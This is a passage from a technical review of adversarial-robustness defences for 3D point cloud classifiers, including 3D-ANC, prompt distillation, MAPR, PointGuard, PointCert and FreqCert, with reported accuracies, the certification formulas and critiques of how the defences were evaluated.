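Huang and colleagues designed 3D-ANC to leave more room between categories, so that an attack has to change a cloud's features more. The last layer of a classifier holds one direction for each category and picks the one that best matches the cloud's features. 3D-ANC sets the angle between every two directions to the largest value that all pairs can share. This angle is 120 degrees for three categories and about 91.5 degrees for the 40 in ModelNet40. The directions can rotate together during training, but the angles between them stay fixed.

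Vases and flower pots would still tend to have similar features, so a second loss acts on the most similar categories:

$$L = -\cos(h, \bar h_k) + \cos(h, \bar h_{k'})$$

Here *h* is the cloud's feature vector, *h̄*<sub>k</sub> is the average feature vector for its own category, and *h̄*<sub>k′</sub> is the average for the nearest other category. Lowering the loss moves *h* towards *h̄*<sub>k</sub> and away from *h̄*<sub>k′</sub>. The method also removes outliers before classification, so it isn't purely a training method.

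3D-ANC raised DGCNN's average accuracy over five common attacks from 27.2% to 80.9%, while the next best defence, PointDP, reached 46.9%. Clean accuracy rose from 88.9% to 90.9%. Results on the same network varied much more under attacks that preserve the object's shape.

| Attack | No defence | Adversarial training | PointDP | PointCutMix | 3D-ANC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KNN | 12.5% | 5.5% | 47.3% | 38.3% | 80.4% |
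| GeoA3 | 4.8% | 4.5% | 61.4% | 53.8% | 31.9% |
| SI-Adv | 2.5% | 3.7% | 13.5% | 41.9% | 28.4% |
| HiT-ADV | 70.1% | 65.6% | 72.5% | 65.6% | 78.5% |

Adversarial training on clouds from a single gradient attack barely helped against SI-Adv and made DGCNN less robust to the other three attacks. PointCutMix did best against SI-Adv, although it trains only on clouds that mix points from two objects and never on attacked ones.

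Across the study's nine attacks, the lowest accuracy on DGCNN was 28.4% with 3D-ANC, 19.5% with PointCutMix and 13.5% with PointDP. 3D-ANC's result was the highest of the three, but far below its headline figure.

Even 28.4% may be too high. On PointNet, fixing the directions in the last layer raised accuracy under an iterative gradient attack from 1.6% to 78.5%, without training on attacked clouds. The new layer may separate the categories much better, or it may leave the attack without a useful gradient. Huang and colleagues describe no adaptive attack that would distinguish these explanations, and they don't make clear whether they recomputed the attacks for each defence.

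### Learning from images and text

Gu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Multimodal Robust Prompt Distillation for 3D Point Cloud Models*, start with a large model that already matches point clouds to written labels. They keep its weights fixed and train only prompts, which are short lists of numbers given to the model along with its input. They use ten prompts with the point cloud and three with the text.

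Three other models act as teachers. One takes depth images of the cloud, in which many small shifts disappear. Another encodes the category names, and the third is a stronger point cloud model that takes the clean object as input. Training moves the features of the prompted model towards those of the teachers, but it leaves out a teacher whenever the correct label isn't among that teacher's top predictions. The teachers aren't used after training, so the defence doesn't slow classification down. The paper presents the method as an alternative to adversarial examples, which take a lot of computation to generate, but according to its supplement, the training data included clouds attacked with PGD.

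Averaged over eight attacks with full access to the model, accuracy on ModelNet40 was 72.6% with the prompts, 65.9% with adversarial training, and 21.1% for the original model. On the real scans of ScanObjectNN, it was 67.4% with the prompts and 64.2% with adversarial training, though adversarial training did better on clean scans (83.5% against 78.8%).

Gu and colleagues also computed the same attacks on PointNet++ and transferred them to the defended model. On ModelNet40, the transferred attacks often did more damage than attacks computed on the defended model itself.

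| Attack | Prompts, full access | Prompts, transferred | Adversarial training, full access | Adversarial training, transferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shifting points | 80.8% | 77.8% | 68.2% | 74.0% |
| Adding points, Hausdorff distance limited | 68.3% | 54.6% | 56.8% | 44.7% |
| AOF | 54.9% | 36.2% | 54.7% | 38.1% |
| AdvPC | 40.0% | 26.4% | 32.6% | 29.3% |
| Average of all eight | 72.6% | 65.7% | 65.9% | 62.4% |

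This is one of the warning signs that Athalye and colleagues list, and it means the attacks with full access missed some changes that fool the classifier. Taking the lower of the two accuracies for each attack gives averages of 65.0% for the prompts and 60.9% for adversarial training, and a better attack could lower even these.

### Rewarding consistent answers

Alonso and colleagues argue that classifiers are fragile because they react strongly to changes that barely affect an object's surface, such as a slightly different sampling of points. Their method, manifold-aligned point recognition (MAPR), uses no attacked clouds. It first adds 17 numbers to each point's three coordinates. One is an estimate of curvature, and the others describe the position and density of points in increasingly large neighbourhoods.

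During training, MAPR also makes a copy of each cloud with a small rotation and some random noise, and adds the loss

$$L_{\text{cons}} = \frac{D(p,\, q)}{\|\Phi(X) - \Phi(X')\|^2 + \epsilon}$$

Here *D* measures how much the predicted probabilities differ between the cloud *X* and its copy *X*′, Φ stands for the added numbers, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The loss is large when the prediction changes a lot but the surface hardly changes.

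MAPR raised average accuracy under eight attacks by 20.0 percentage points on ModelNet40 and 8.8 on the hardest version of ScanObjectNN. The table averages the paper's results over five classifiers.

| Test | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | MAPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelNet40 | 47.0% | 57.5% | 67.1% |
| ModelNet40, outlier removal added | 67.6% | 73.6% | 76.8% |
| ScanObjectNN | 25.9% | 31.6% | 34.8% |
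| ScanObjectNN, outlier removal added | 39.0% | 42.7% | 41.9% |

Without outlier removal, MAPR beat adversarial training on every classifier except DGCNN and took about half as long to train. The comparison may favour MAPR, because the adversarial training used only attacks that limit the total squared shift, while three of the eight test attacks limit the shift in each coordinate separately.

On real scans, some attacks still succeed almost every time. PointNet trained with MAPR was 6.0% accurate under PGD with a limit on each coordinate, 1.6% when the attacker added 100 points, and 1.5% under an attack computed on several surrogates. The surrogate attack also lowered accuracy more than per-coordinate PGD did for all five MAPR classifiers on ModelNet40. The paper doesn't give the size limits of the two attacks, so the surrogate attack may simply have made larger changes. A thorough test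 would also have to compute gradients through the 17 added numbers, but Alonso and colleagues don't describe how their attacks handle them.

### A proof by majority vote

Certified robustness methods calculate, for each cloud, how many points an attacker could change without changing the predicted label. Certified accuracy at 30 points, for example, is the share of test clouds that the classifier labels correctly and for which this number is at least 30. No attack that changes 30 points or fewer can push accuracy on the test set below that share, so the guarantee doesn't depend on how strong the tested attacks were.

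Liu, Jia and Gong (2021), in *PointGuard*, classify many random subsets of the cloud and take the most common label. If an attacker modifies *r* of the *n* points, the share of subsets of *k* points that contain none of the modified ones is

$$\binom{n-r}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

If an attacker modifies 30 of a cloud's 1,024 points, 61.9% of the possible 16-point subsets contain no modified points. In the worst case, the attacker controls the votes of the other 38.1%. Suppose 90% of the subsets originally vote "chair" and 5% vote "stool". The attacker can at most lower "chair" to 51.9% and raise "stool" to 43.1%, so the label stays "chair".

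On ModelNet40, PointGuard had a certified accuracy of 69.7% with 30 modified points, while an actual attack of that size reduced an ordinary PointNet to 0%. PointGuard estimates the shares from a sample of subsets because there are too many to classify them all, so its guarantee has a small chance of being wrong, such as one in 1,000.

Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *PointCert*, remove this uncertainty by dividing the cloud into groups that don't overlap.

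1. A hash function turns each point's coordinates into a large number that looks random but is always the same for the same coordinates. This number determines the point's group.
2. The classifier labels every group that isn't empty.
3. The most common label wins, and a fixed order of labels settles ties.

Adding or dropping a point affects one group. Modifying a point can affect two, the one it leaves and the one it joins. If the winning label has *M*<sub>1</sub> votes and the runner-up *M*<sub>2</sub>, and the winner also wins ties, the number of points an attacker can change without changing the label is

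$$t = \left\lfloor \frac{M_1 - M_2}{2\tau} \right\rfloor$$

where τ is 1 for adding or dropping and 2 for modifying or any mixture of the three. The 2 is there because each vote that switches from the winner to the runner-up narrows the lead by two.

Suppose 100 groups cast 80 votes for "chair", 12 for "stool" and 8 for other labels. The lead is 68, so the label survives 34 added points, 34 dropped points or 17 modified ones. If 34 added points each switch a vote from "chair" to "stool", the two labels tie at 46 votes and "chair" wins the tie, but a 35th added point could change the label.

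When the attacker could add, drop or modify up to 50 points in any combination, PointCert reached a certified accuracy of 79% on ModelNet40, compared with 0% for PointGuard. By the formula, certifying 50 such changes requires a lead of 200 votes, and so at least 200 groups. A cloud of 1,024 points would then have about five points per group. Ordinary classifiers do badly on such small groups, so Zhang and colleagues suggest training the classifier on them or, where retraining isn't possible, using another network to complete each group's point cloud first.

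They also prove that no method could certify more changes for this kind of vote without knowing something about the classifier behind it.

### What the proof leaves out

The guarantees of PointGuard and PointCert limit how many points an attacker can change, but not how far those points move. Shifting every point slightly therefore counts as modifying the whole cloud. As a result, the first attack of Xiang and colleagues, which moved points by about 1% of the object's radius, can fall outside the guarantees, as can a slight rotation or ordinary sensor noise. In PointCert, even a tiny change to a coordinate usually moves the point to another group, so when every point shifts, the vote may stay the same but the proof no longer guarantees it.

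Randomised smoothing, a method from image classification, can guarantee that small shifts in the points won't change the label. It classifies many copies of the cloud with random noise added to every point. The guarantee holds as long as the square root of the sum of the squared shifts stays below a limit. A limit of 0.5 would cover one point moving by 0.5, or 1,024 points each moving by about 0.016. The guarantee requires the number of points to stay the same, so it doesn't cover added or dropped points.

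*Certified L2-Norm Robustness of 3D Point Cloud Recognition in the Frequency Domain* (2025) presents FreqCert, which certifies robustness to the same kind of shift by dividing each cloud into 32 smaller clouds of 128 points according to its frequencies. On ModelNet40, it had higher certified accuracy than randomised smoothing at every size of shift tested. None of these four methods guarantees robustness against an attacker who adds a few points and also shifts all the others slightly.
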